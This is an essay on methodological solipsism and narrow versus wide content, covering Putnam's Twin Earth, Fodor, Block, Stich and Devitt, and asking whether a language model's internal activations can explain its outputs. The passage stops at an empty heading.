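# Methodological Solipsism and Language Models: Are Internal Roles Enough to Explain What a Model Does?

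## What are internal roles and wide content, and how did two-factor theory divide the work?

Methodological solipsism is the rule that psychologists should explain what a thinker does by the thinker's internal states alone, without considering whether those states are true, what they refer to or what the surrounding world is like. Philosophers debated the rule as it applied to human minds in the 1970s and 1980s. The same debate now applies to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because researchers can record the numbers inside a model while it runs and try to explain its answers from them.

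Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a state's internal role and its wide content. A state's internal role consists of what causes it within a system and what it causes there in turn. Hunger, for instance, arises from signals in the gut, and in someone who believes there is bread in the cupboard, it leads to a decision to open the cupboard. Wide content is harder to define without an example, and most philosophers approach it through a thought experiment.

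### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is not H2O. It has a long, complicated formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell the two apart. The people of Twin Earth speak English and call it "water".

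In 1750, no chemist on either planet knew what either liquid was made of. Oscar lives on Earth at that time, and his double on Twin Earth matches him in appearance, feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. When Oscar says "water" he refers to H2O, and when Twin Oscar says "water" he refers to XYZ, although neither man could discover this and nothing inside them differs. So what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the speaker's words refer to.

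Putnam held that "water" excluded XYZ even in 1750, though one might think the word then covered any clear, drinkable liquid. On his account, a person who teaches the word by pointing at a glass means whatever is the same liquid as most of what speakers around them call "water", and finding out which samples are the same may take a great deal of scientific work. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been wrong, and later chemists could correct the mistake without changing what the word meant.

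The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes a flaw in the example. Human bodies are mostly water, so Twin Oscar cannot be an exact duplicate of Oscar unless he too contains H2O. Putnam's other cases avoid this problem. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that he had the same concept of both. His word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on other English speakers who can tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor.

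Philosophers soon extended the point from words to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet. Twin Oscar has never seen or talked about water, so it is hard to see how he could believe anything about it. His corresponding belief is about XYZ.

Narrow content is content that a system's internal states fix on their own, so any exact duplicate of the system must share it. Wide content (some authors say "broad") depends partly on what a state refers to outside the system, and it therefore has truth conditions in the actual world. For example, Oscar's belief is true if H2O is wet, and Twin Oscar's is true if XYZ is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the contrast with a penny. Narrow content is like the penny's shape, which any exact duplicate must share, while wide content is partly like the penny's being in a particular pocket, which a duplicate need not share.

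Not everyone accepts both kinds of content. Tyler Burge, who used thought experiments to argue that content depends on social surroundings as much as chemical ones, doubts that psychology has much use for narrow content. Gabriel Segal suspects instead that ordinary content is narrow, because people reasoned with and acted on concepts such as *ghost* and *phlogiston*, which refer to nothing. Two-factor theorists take a middle position and hold that many beliefs have both kinds.

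### Where the phrase came from

In epistemology, "methodological solipsism" also means the view that philosophy must start from the self and its states. Putnam gave the phrase its sense in the philosophy of psychology, where it names the assumption, which he found in Descartes and in nearly all traditional philosophical psychology, that no psychological state, properly so called, presupposes the existence of any individual besides its subject. Jealousy in the everyday sense breaks this rule, since nobody can be jealous of a rival who does not exist. A psychologist who keeps the rule has to redefine jealousy as a state that a person could equally have toward a hallucination.

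Putnam used the name to attack a set of ideas. Traditional theories of meaning held that to know a word's meaning is to be in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines what the word applies to. If methodological solipsism is also true, two people who are alike inside must refer to the same things. Oscar and Twin Oscar are the counterexample. Putnam also thought the rule was unlikely to help science. It helps only if internal states interact with one another tightly enough for psychologists to state laws about them alone, and he took three centuries of failed mentalistic psychology as strong evidence that they do not.

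Five years later, Jerry Fodor used the phrase for an approach he recommended. In a paper reprinted in the collection *Mind Design*, he argued that mental processes respond only to the form of representations, and that this "formality condition" amounts to "a sort of methodological solipsism".

### Block's division of labor

If Putnam was right, meaning cannot both be in the head and determine reference. One response is to split meaning into two parts. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Ned Block (1986) began with a pair of sentences. Sentence (1) is "I am in danger of being run over", and sentence (2) gives the same warning with his own name in place of "I".

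Suppose Block believes he is Napoleon. If he comes to believe (1), he jumps. If he comes to believe (2), he may stay where he is and feel sorry for Ned Block. Yet when Block says them, the two sentences ascribe the same property to the same man, so they are true or false together. Two strangers on different streets might each have the belief they would express with (1). Their beliefs are about different people, and one may be true while the other is false, but both strangers glance at the traffic and leap aside.

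Sentences have the same wide meaning when they ascribe the same properties to the same individuals. They have the same narrow meaning when they pick out individuals in the same way, whoever those individuals are. Block's (1) and (2) have the same wide meaning but different narrow meanings, and the reverse is true of the two strangers' sentences. Wide meaning therefore does not contain narrow meaning as a part, although the terms suggest that it does.

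The example also shows why narrow meaning is the better guide to what a person will decide or do. Someone who learns only the wide meaning of Block's belief knows that he takes a certain man to be in danger, and that the man is in fact Block, but not whether Block realizes this, which determines whether he jumps. Block claimed this advantage for narrow meaning only so long as one ignores information about the external world. He allowed that wide meaning may sometimes predict better, as with people who avoid open spaces however they describe those spaces to themselves.

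Whether a thought is true can depend on things outside the thinker's head. Suppose a teenager on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth each think "Michael Jackson struts", each about the star of her own planet. If the Earth star struts but the Twin Earth star cannot and has a stuntman do it for him, the first girl's thought is true and the second girl's is false, with no relevant difference between their heads. The internal role their thoughts share still explains why both girls buy tickets. It also determines which person the name would refer to in each setting, much as the rule for "I" determines that it refers to whoever is speaking.

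Block gave a similar example about water. He and his double each notice that their pants are on fire, think "Water, thank God, puts out fires", and jump into a pool. Block's pool is full of H2O and his double's is full of XYZ. A psychologist would want to explain both jumps in the same way.

Two-factor theory turns these observations into an account of meaning. One factor is conceptual role, the part a representation plays in the reasoning and deliberation that mediate between sensory input and behavior. This factor lies entirely in the head. Block illustrated it with an arrow in an imagined inner code. The arrow means "if … then" provided that the inner sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL" tends to produce "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL" when combined with "FELIX IS A CAT", and tends to block "FELIX IS A CAT" when combined with "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL". This condition depends only on what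 the symbols cause inside the system. The other factor ties representations to what they refer to and to their truth conditions. Block left the nature of this factor open, and a causal theory of reference would be one option.

Block also argued that psychologists need the narrow way of sorting. He imagined a tour bus filled half with Earth people and half with Twin Earth people, whose genes and lifelong sensory stimulation do not differ in any relevant way. The passengers still differ in their beliefs and preferences under wide sorting, because only the Earth half believe that water is wet or would rather drink water than gasoline. A psychologist tracing the passengers' differences to genes and environment would have to attribute many of them to a factor that had made no physical difference to anyone's body. Block called that "a kind of action at a distance". The argument has force against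 a psychology that sorts only widely, though Block granted that Burge's doubts needed an answer from the details of psychological practice.

Two-factor theory does not settle when two states have the same conceptual role, which Block called its crucial question. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not, it is unclear whether their concepts differ or only their opinions about tigers. Block hoped to replace sameness of role with degrees of similarity. A second objection, from Fodor, is that meaning without its relation to the world may not be meaning at all. Block thought this dispute was only about words. Narrow meaning could be one determinant of meaning without being a kind of meaning, and he was happy for readers to rename it. His reply allows one to hold that internal roles explain behavior without holding that they amount to content of any sort.

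Gilbert Harman, another defender of conceptual roles, did not divide meaning into two factors. His conceptual roles include the objects that a person sees and handles. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, called such roles "long-arm" and his own, which stop at the skin, "short-arm". The internal roles at issue for language models are short-arm.

### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple numerical units. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that during training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Makers of chatbots then train the network further on example conversations and on human rankings of its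 replies. After that, the weights stay fixed. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that a model therefore does not learn while in use, though the text it is given, its context, still affects what it produces.

To produce a reply, the model turns each token of the context into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with information from other tokens, so that the list for "it" comes to reflect what "it" stands for. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They depend on the weights and the context, and they last only for the run. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, such as a high one for "be" after "To be or not to". A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

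Engineers can control the chance involved in sampling. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats sampling as a function that takes the probabilities and a random number and returns a token, so if the random numbers are fixed, the input text determines the output text. Putnam had to imagine a second planet to get internal duplicates, but with language models they are ordinary. Suppose two people in different towns each type that the pharmacy on Mill Road has closed and ask where else to buy aspirin. The pharmacy has closed in one town but not in the other. If the weights, text and random numbers are the same, and the hardware does the arithmetic identically, the two runs match in every activation and every word of the reply.

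Whether anything in those runs refers to a pharmacy is a separate question. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, approached it by imagining a "pure thinker/talker", a being that can think, take in language and produce language but has no other senses. Such a being could come to think about Obama by receiving sentences about him, much as newspaper readers do, because the word "Obama" in those sentences traces back through a community of speakers to the man. The Twin Earth argument then applies even to beings without sight or taste. If two physically identical thinker/talkers process the word "water", one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, the first refers to H2O and the second to XYZ.

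If language models can refer at all, Chalmers sees no obvious reason why their referents could not depend on their surroundings in the same way, though he does not claim that the models are such beings. Many researchers deny that the models can refer. Millière and Buckner report Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's view that a system that learns only from text cannot acquire meaning, along with several proposals on which models inherit reference from the people who wrote the text.

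Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to some philosophers' view that a model can gain reference only when it learns from human feedback. If that training happened to leave a model's weights unchanged, there could be two identical models, one with reference and one without. Engineers copy and back up models all the time, and Søgaard finds this result absurd. The objection does not apply to Chalmers's case, where both duplicates refer, but to different things. Søgaard still counts external causes, including training data, as part of what gives models reference.

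The internal factor is also hard to apply to models. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models learn conceptual roles from text, because people use their concepts when they write. Millière and Buckner reply that Block's roles ran from sensory input to behavior, and that models have neither in any straightforward sense. They also doubt that statistical patterns among words amount to inferences. An internal role in the plain causal sense requires less. An activation pattern has one if the weights and the context produce it and it changes the output, even if nothing in the model counts as inference.

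### Three questions that the debate runs together

Suppose someone asks a model whether the town museum opens on Mondays, and the model answers that it does.

The model answered "yes" because of its weights, the words of the question and the resulting activations, which made "yes" more likely than "no". The museum's opening hours influenced the answer, if at all, through text that somebody had written about them earlier.

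Explaining why the answer was right or wrong requires facts about the museum. If its director decided last week to close on Mondays, the same words from the same activations are now a mistake, even though nothing in the model has changed.

A pattern of activations in the model might refer to the museum, track only how people write about museums, or be about nothing. Which of these is true depends on a theory of reference, and knowing the answer would not by itself explain how the model arrived at "yes". *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes this point against theories on which models inherit reference from their training text. It argues that these theories do not yet explain what internal organization lets the inherited reference guide what a model does.

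These questions are easy to confuse. Even if the activations fully account for a model's output, it doesn't follow that nothing in the model is about the world. In Oscar's case and in the case of the pools, the internal explanation is complete and the reference is still real. Similarly, even if explaining the model's success requires mentioning the museum, the model need not have states about the museum. A locksmith has to mention the shape of the lock to explain why a key opened a door, but that doesn't make the key about the lock.

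## Why did Fodor hold that psychology should ignore truth and reference?

Jerry Fodor accepted that people refer to things and that some of their beliefs are true. He wrote that he knew the baseball pitcher Robin Roberts had won 28 games, and that he could think about Roberts only because some real relation held between them. But he held that psychologists should ignore truth and reference when they explain what people do. *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (Fodor, 1980), reprinted in *Mind Design*, gives four main arguments for this rule. Most of them concern what can go on inside a thinker's head. Only the argument about salt, near the end, counts against studying a thinker's relations to the world.

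### The formality condition

Fodor began with the representational theory of mind, which he thought most cognitive psychologists accepted. According to this theory, a person who thinks that Marvin is melancholy stands in a certain relation to a mental representation, something like an inner sentence, whose content is that Marvin is melancholy. A person who thinks that Sam is melancholy has a different representation, while one who hopes that Marvin is melancholy has the same representation but a different relation to it.

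The computational theory of mind adds that mental processes respond to representations only through their form, which Fodor called the formality condition. He explained "form" mostly by what it excludes, so that a process is formal if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Putting a list of words in alphabetical order is formal because only the letters matter, but picking out the words that name something edible is not, because it depends on what the words mean. Syntax is the standard case of form, though Fodor also counted the mental rotation of an image, which has no obvious syntax, and he admitted that the notion was still intuitive and metaphorical. If the condition holds, two beliefs can differ in content only if the representations involved differ in form.

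We can see how the condition leads to solipsism by thinking of the mind as a computer with a memory tape and the senses as devices that write on it. What the computer does next depends on the marks on the tape, regardless of whether the senses recorded the surroundings accurately or a demon typed the marks to deceive the computer.

Fodor's example was a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, which could discuss a small world of blocks in something close to English. It stacked the blocks to order, reported where they were, recalled earlier arrangements and made simple plans. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had given the program's memory the data it would have held if they had. Fodor described the program as a computer "which dreams that it's a robot". He concluded that all its beliefs were false and that this made no difference to how it worked.

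Fodor drew a stronger conclusion about a machine that answers baseball questions. Asked about the best National League season since Dizzy Dean's, it types that Robin Roberts won 28. Fodor held that the machine does not thereby refer to Roberts. Its programmer may read the output as a statement about him, but the computation would run the same way if nobody did. This is hard to reconcile with what Fodor wrote about the block program. A false belief has to represent the world as being some way, so if the baseball machine's symbols are about nothing, the block program ought to have no false beliefs, only states that people read as beliefs. The formality condition does not settle which description is right, because the program runs identically under both.

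### Predicting what John will do

Suppose that John wants to meet the girl who lives next door, and that this is how he thinks of her. He will probably call on his neighbor, and he may say "I want to meet the girl who lives next door". Suppose instead that John wants to meet a certain girl who happens to live next door. Now we can predict very little about what he will do, because he may believe that she lives in Latvia.

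Philosophers call the first reading of "John wants to meet the girl next door" opaque and the second transparent. A transparent reading identifies the object of the desire, and an opaque one also conveys how the person thinks of it. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. He courted her while he thought of her as Jocasta, and tragedy followed when he came to think of her as his mother.

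Fodor inferred that psychologists who want to explain behavior should sort mental states by how people represent things to themselves. He added that the formality condition allows no other way. On a transparent reading, the belief that the Morning Star rises in the East is the same as the belief that the Evening Star does, since both are Venus. But the form of two representations can't guarantee that they refer to the same thing.

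The example shows that knowing what John's desire refers to is not enough to predict what he does, but it leaves open whether reference adds anything once we also know the description he has in mind. Fodor thought that everyday talk about beliefs was "semi-transparent", because it takes some account of reference. If Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", their beliefs can differ in truth and still lead to the same behavior, as with Block's two strangers who leap out of the traffic. Fodor recommended sorting beliefs both with regard to reference and without it, but he ignored reference for the rest of the paper.

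Fodor also needed content to match form, because otherwise sorting mental states by form would not capture what people have in mind. Block and Bromberger questioned this match in *States' rights*, a commentary published alongside his paper. Suppose the mind's inner code has a single symbol, "bank". A system with a built-in clock could take it to mean riverbanks on Mondays and financial banks on Tuesdays. More plausibly, a system could apply one set of procedures to the symbol after talk of checks and another after talk of fishing. In either case, one form would have two contents.

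Block and Bromberger expected Fodor to say that these were really two forms, with the clock reading or the context counting as part of the symbol's spelling. They objected that if every internal difference that changes a symbol's role counts as a difference in form, then "no difference in content without a difference in form" is almost trivial. Fodor gave the answer they expected, and their objection did not trouble him. He explained that the formality condition required only that theorists specify representations without mentioning meaning, and was never about how to count them.

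This makes the condition easier to satisfy but less informative. It now restricts which terms psychologists can use and implies little about what representations are like. A language model satisfies it automatically. The list of numbers for "bank" in a sentence about fishing comes to differ from the list for "bank" in a sentence about loans, and a researcher can describe the difference arithmetically.

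### Acting on the truth and acting on a belief

Fodor also suspected that the idea of a mental process that responds to truth was flawed in principle. But he rejected one familiar argument for this, that people can never compare a belief with the world because they have access to the world only through their representations of it. Truth may consist in a match with the world even if people find out what is true by comparing their beliefs with one another and looking for the best explanation.

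His own argument compares two rules:

(a) If it is the case that P, do such and such.

(b) If you believe it is the case that P, do such and such.

If P is "it is raining" and the action is taking an umbrella, rule (a) is to take an umbrella if it is raining, and rule (b) is to take one if you believe that it is raining. The rules are not equivalent. If you wrongly believe that it is raining, you comply with (b) by taking the umbrella and with (a) by leaving it at home. But you would go about following them in the same way. To follow (a), you would look out of the window or check the forecast until you had done your best to find out whether it was raining, and the belief you ended up with is all you need to follow (b). Fodor illustrated the problem with a third rule: do such and such if P, whether or not you believe that P. He compared this to the advice to buy low and sell high. Everyone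 knows what complying with it would be like, but knowing that doesn't help anyone do it.

A thinker has no mental operation that he performs only when his belief is true, rather than whenever he holds it. Fodor called this only a sketch of an argument, but it is a good one for a thinker's own present beliefs, and he noted that it applies only to those. It doesn't cover beliefs about what other people believe. Jones, for example, can do one thing if it is raining and another if Smith believes that it is raining.

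A psychologist who studies Jones is in the same position toward him as Jones is toward Smith. She can look out of the window and see that Jones is wrong. So the argument restricts what can happen in Jones's head, but the psychologist can still mention the weather when she explains why Jones got wet. Fodor agreed that his case for the formality condition was not by itself a case against what he called "naturalistic" psychology, which studies people's relations to their surroundings.

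### Waiting for chemistry

Fodor agreed in principle with a division of labor in which computational psychologists study the formal processes and naturalistic psychologists study the relations that make representations refer to things. But he argued that, in practice, nobody would ever get naturalistic psychology done.

Suppose psychologists want a law that specifies when a thought is about salt. It would have a form like "a thought is about salt if the thinker bears relation R to …", with a description of salt in the gap. Because this is a law, the description has to pick out salt by properties that figure in laws of nature. "What Granny likes with her herring" may pick out salt, but there are no laws about what Granny likes. Fodor thought the everyday word "salt" was no better. "NaCl" would do, but chemists had to supply it. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield had made a similar point in 1933,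 when he wrote that we can define "salt" accurately because chemists know what salt is, but that nobody has an equally precise definition of "love" or "hate". People can think about anything, so naturalistic psychologists would have to wait until all the other sciences were complete.

Fodor first put the argument in terms of Putnam's claim that "water" refers to H2O, but the salt version does not depend on any view about Twin Earth. He also applied it to ordinary objects, arguing that there are no laws about pencils as such. A law connecting pencils with the word "pencil" would therefore have to describe pencils in something like the vocabulary of physics, and he did not expect such a description in the next three hundred years. Behaviorists had avoided the problem by calling pencils the "discriminative stimulus" for saying "pencil". Fodor thought this only restated, in technical terms, the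 common knowledge that "pencil" refers to pencils.

The computer scientist Eugene Charniak, in another commentary on the paper, accepted the conclusion and thought nothing was lost. He imagined connecting a television camera to a suitably programmed computer and testing whether it could name a pencil, counting as a pencil anything that at least four out of five consumers took for one. Fodor replied that this criterion was badly underdescribed. Charniak also imagined a program so much like Fodor that it would write a paper on methodological solipsism, as a language model can now do on request. In the paper, the program would claim to be tied to the world just as the city of Cincinnati is, and the real Fodor would have to insist that "Cincinnati" was only a formal object to the program.

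Charniak inferred that a theory of relations to the world could have no empirical consequences beyond those of the formal theory. That is plausible if we only want to predict which words the machine prints or which way it turns its wheels. But he also wanted his machine to drive through Boston traffic, and whether it arrives depends partly on the traffic.

Psychologists can use reference in an explanation before anyone has a science of reference, just as cooks used salt before there were chemists. The salt argument may be right that such a science needs laws, and that the laws need vocabulary from the finished sciences, but psychologists don't have to wait for it.

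In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that content had no role in scientific psychology. Much later, in *Replies to Critics*, he conceded that flourishing branches of psychology appear to rely on beliefs and desires with ordinary content, including research on biases in judgment and on how children come to understand other people's minds. He added that philosophers had hardly analyzed how explanation works in these fields, so those fields might turn out to use some other notion of content.

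### What knowledge adds to belief

Fodor accepted that the formality condition limits what psychology can explain. Nobody can know something false, so whether a person knows that the shop is open depends partly on whether it is open. If psychologists may not mention truth, they can have a theory of belief but not of knowledge. The same goes for perception, since nobody can see what is not there. Macbeth hallucinated a dagger. If a dagger had been there, he would have seen it, but the formality condition does not let psychologists distinguish the two states by whether the dagger is real.

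Stich (1978) had already given a reason to think that psychology loses little by ignoring truth and reference. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, he imagined a technology that could build an atom-for-atom replica of a living person. He proposed that a theory meant to explain behavior may use only properties that a person shares with any such replica. He called this the principle of psychological autonomy.

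The principle excludes both knowledge and memory. Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. His belief explains the answer. If his teacher had only been guessing, Jones would not have known it, but he would have written the same thing. Stich concluded that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant." Similarly, a replica of someone who watched the Watergate hearings would seem to remember them without having seen them, and would talk about them in the same way.

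Block and Bromberger thought that excluding knowledge from psychology went too far in at least the case of elementary arithmetic. Knowing arithmetic does not seem to involve a relation to anything outside the thinker in the way that knowing about shops does. They suggested that our relation to such truths might be a distinct type of cognitive state, properly called knowledge, whose causes and effects psychologists could study without looking beyond the thinker. Fodor answered only part of this, saying that the rest was very hard. He wrote that a mind can respond to logical truth if some formal property always accompanies it, much as derivability accompanies validity.

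Stich then applied the principle to ordinary beliefs. He believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, and when someone asks, he answers "Yes, I have". A replica of him built this morning gives the same answer and is wrong, since it has never tasted any wine. Stich assumed that two beliefs are of different types if one is true and the other false, so he and his replica have different beliefs. But the autonomy principle implies that they share every property that explains their behavior, so his belief that he has tasted the wine cannot explain his answer.

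Stich gave three more cases of this kind. In the first, someone freezes him, ships him to Iceland and thaws him a century or two later, still believing that there are strawberry farms nearby. In the second, two men, one on Earth and one on its double, believe that a philosopher called "Saul Kripke" was born in "Nebraska", but only one of them is right. In the third, an ancestor in 1700 hears that lizards dissolve in water and believes it. His belief is false, but his double's is true, because some lizards on the other planet do dissolve in the liquid called "water" there. If this is right, very many ordinary explanations by belief fail to pick out a property that a psychological theory could use.

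Stich qualified the assumption about truth in an appendix. If Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, it is equally natural to say that they have the same belief or different ones. Stich therefore limited his conclusion to theories that treat belief as a relation to something that represents the world truly or falsely, such as a proposition.

The autonomy principle is the more doubtful premise. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich (2011) recalled that he had thought it intuitively obvious and had given little support for it, and that critics, including Tyler Burge, denied that psychologists follow it. The replica cases do show that replacing a person with a duplicate would not change the next words or movements, but the principle follows only if psychologists have nothing else to explain.

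### Syntax or narrow meaning?

One can answer Stich by dividing the belief about the wine into an inner part, which the replica shares, and a relation to Stich's past, which the replica lacks. Stich agreed that some such analysis must be possible, but he doubted that the inner part would be a belief, because by itself it would have no truth value, refer to nothing and represent nothing.

In his 1983 book, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stephen Stich proposed a psychology that doesn't use content at all. According to his "syntactic theory of the mind", psychologists can match mental states with abstract sentences and use the syntax of those sentences to describe how the states affect one another, without asking what any sentence means.

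Stich also had a reason for this step that does not depend on replicas. He thought ordinary attributions of content were too vague, and too dependent on the person making them, to be useful in science. His example was Mrs. T, a real elderly woman who was losing her memory. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she could still answer that he was assassinated, but she could not say whether assassinated people die. Stich held that we would no longer say she believed McKinley was assassinated, because whether we attribute a belief to someone depends on how closely their other beliefs resemble ours.

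Fodor accepted the formality condition and still wanted psychologists to explain behavior by the content of beliefs and desires. Stich could not see how Fodor could hold both views. Fodor replied that the laws of psychology could be about content while the mechanisms behind them were formal. Similarly, it is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children, but the genetic mechanism behind that law does not involve tallness.

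Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, argued that this answer fails and that words such as "formal" and "nonsemantic" had been used for two different claims as if they were one. The first is that the laws of psychology mention only syntax, meaning relations among representations. The second is that they mention only narrow meaning, which can include a representation's links to sensory stimulation and behavior. Fodor's arguments seem to support the radical claim about syntax only if one overlooks the difference.

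Devitt's case for separating syntax from narrow meaning depends on where a mental process starts and ends. When a person infers "the match is off" from "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining", syntax is enough to describe the step, and the comparison with a computer is apt. But minds also have to get from the sight of an animal to a thought about it, and from a thought to an action. The sight of an echidna is not a representation in the thinker's inner code, so it has no syntactic relation to anything. An inner word has the narrow meaning "echidna" rather than "platypus" partly because echidna-like stimulation triggers it. A person's replica would share that link, so the argument from replicas does not exclude it from psychology.

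This dispute is partly about labels, because Stich defined his theory to cover thoughts' causal links with stimuli and behavior as well as with each other, and he proposed to describe all these links syntactically. But Devitt is right on a point of substance. If psychologists describe only the interactions among inner symbols, they leave out how thoughts begin and what they lead to. Stich objected that narrow content, in Fodor's version, groups mental states too coarsely for a serious science.

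Devitt's objection is weaker for a model that takes in and produces only text. The model's inputs and outputs are already symbols, so a description of how symbols lead to other symbols covers every step from prompt to reply. Whether the roles in that description count as narrow meaning is a separate question.

Block and Bromberger asked Fodor why "meaning" was on his list of things that mental processes cannot respond to. They could not see how his arguments, which concerned truth and reference, extended to every aspect of meaning. Fodor replied that he had expected trouble over this. He hoped to remove meaning from the list by treating one kind of content as a representation's role in inference and adding a separate theory of truth and reference, but he had no argument that this would work. This proposal is close to the two-factor theory that Block published six years later.

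### Fodor's change of mind

During the 1980s Fodor came to understand narrow content as a mathematical function from a thinker's surroundings to wide content. The function for Oscar's "water" thoughts yields H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Oscar and his double share this function, so psychologists could use it to explain what both of them do.

Fodor gave up this view in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). According to Brook and Stainton's *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, he still held that psychologists must use belief and desire and that cognitive processes are computations over syntactic structures. But he now took the content of a mental state to consist only of causal or lawlike relations between brain states and the world. The laws of psychology would therefore concern wide content, while the processes that implemented them would remain formal.

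This raises a problem that methodological solipsism had avoided. If nothing in the head can respond to a state's relation to the world, why should behavior follow laws that mention that relation? Fodor answered that form and wide content seldom vary independently. He argued that Twin Earth cases are impossible under the actual laws of nature, so psychology need not account for them. He treated people such as Oedipus, who think of one person under two descriptions without realizing it, as exceptions that a science can tolerate. In 1980 he had used Oedipus as one of his main examples in favor of sorting beliefs by description.

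Fodor's retreat from narrow content may also be smaller than it looks. If a state's content depends on what would cause that state, and either H2O or XYZ would cause Oscar's "water" thoughts, then Oscar and his double could have the same content. Wide content of this kind would explain much of what narrow content was meant to explain. Jacob (2020) raises a different worry in *Coping with informational atomism*, arguing that Fodor's view of content deprives it of the causal role that psychologists expect it to have.

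Devitt changed his mind in the same direction. In 1991 he defended a psychology of narrow meaning, but in *A Priori Convictions About Psychology* (1997) he called the belief that scientific explanations of behavior must be narrow a mistaken conviction, which its supporters held without argument and which he had once tentatively shared. He took up the example of sugar, which dissolves in both lemonade and iced tea. It is reasonable to explain both cases by the sugar's solubility, because this internal property accounts for most of what happens. Twin Earth stories encourage people to think that behavior is always like this, because the two men in them are identical inside and differ only in which liquid they hand to a friend.

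But the causal theories of reference that Devitt favors suggest that the internal part of a word's meaning may be very thin. The same internal factor might, in other surroundings, be involved in handing over milk or gold, or in kicking something. It would then explain little about why a person gave water to Mary. Devitt did not claim to know how often this happens. He thought it depends on the details of how words come to refer, and that philosophers cannot settle it in advance.

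## Does the answer depend on how a model's behavior is described?

Stich held that a replica of him, built this morning, would behave just as he does. Whether this is true depends on what we count as behavior. Stich can pay his plumber by writing a check. His replica can make the same marks on the paper, but it has no bank account, so it doesn't pay the plumber.

A narrow description of behavior mentions only what an internal duplicate would share, such as the movements of a hand. A wide description also mentions things outside the agent, such as the plumber and the bank. Both kinds of description also apply to a language model working as an agent, where software carries out the commands it writes. If the model writes a command to delete a file, the narrow description is that it emitted a few tokens, and a wide one is that it deleted the only copy of someone's thesis.

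Internal states look sufficient to explain the tokens, but also explaining the file deletion may seem to require states that are about files.

### Do Oscar and his twin do the same thing?

Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that psychologists already sort mental states by their relations to the environment. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, rejects both of his arguments. In the first, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh because he doesn't know that arthritis is a disease of the joints. His duplicate lives in a community where "arthritis" also covers a disease of the leg bones. The man's belief is false and his duplicate's is true, so they seem to be different beliefs. Since psychologists describe beliefs in these terms ("he believes that he has arthritis"), Burge concluded that they sort beliefs partly by the believer's community.

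Burge's second argument concerned David Marr's theory of vision, which explains how the visual system works out the shapes of things from flat images. Burge held that the theory identifies a visual state partly by what normally causes it. In a world with different optical laws, something else might regularly cause the same physical state in an identical perceiver, and that state would then carry different information.

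He argued similarly that surroundings that leave no trace on a person's body can still affect how we should classify the person's actions. When Oscar says "Bring water", he asks for H2O. Twin Oscar makes the same sounds but asks for XYZ. If psychologists want to explain requests and not only sounds, the twins do different things, perhaps because they are in different mental states.

Fodor replied in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics* that scientists sort things by their causal powers, meaning the effects they would have in every situation that the laws of nature allow. He imagined calling every particle in the universe an "H-particle" while one of his dimes lay heads up, and a "T-particle" while it lay tails up. He could then change every particle's type by turning over the dime. No physicist would adopt this scheme, because whether something is an H-particle or a T-particle makes no difference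 to what it does. Fodor thought that a psychology that separates Oscar's thoughts from his twin's would be just as pointless.

But Oscar's thoughts get him H2O and his twin's thoughts get him XYZ, which looks like a difference in their effects. *Content for psychology*, a book chapter in defense of narrow content, argues that the thoughts have the same causal powers. If the twins changed places, Oscar would ask for and drink XYZ on Twin Earth, just as his twin does now, and his twin would drink H2O on Earth. They get different drinks because they are on different planets.

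Fodor also had a shorter answer. If the twins' requests count as different behavior, he argued, their brain states must differ too, since Oscar's brain state leads him to ask for water. Nobody thinks the twins' brains differ, so he concluded that their requests are the same behavior. Egan showed the flaw in this argument with an example of two answering machines. A company sells one to a single person, and it plays "I love you. Please leave a message." It sells a physically identical machine to the Isle of View Hotel, where it plays "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The machines make the same sounds but give different messages, and nobody would infer from this that they differ inside.

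The example counts against both sides because both assume that different behavior must come from different internal states. That assumption is false if we classify behavior partly by its context. So Fodor can't show that the twins behave alike by pointing out that their brains are alike, and his opponents can't show that the twins' mental states differ by pointing out that they ask for different liquids.

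Egan also rejected Fodor's general claim about science. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by how it formed. If animals exactly like the extinct pterodactyl evolved again, biologists would count them as a new species because of their ancestry. H-particles are a poor scientific category because they explain nothing that ordinary physics doesn't already explain. Wide sorting in psychology might have the same fault, but we would have to examine psychology to find out.

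There is some evidence that it does for everyday explanations. Brian Loar imagined a diary that could have come from either planet, with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We can explain why the diarist stayed ashore, and predict what she will do next, without knowing which liquid she was looking at. Egan found this explanation correct and complete. But it explains her behavior described as staying out of the water, not as avoiding a particular liquid.

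### How narrow states can explain wide achievements

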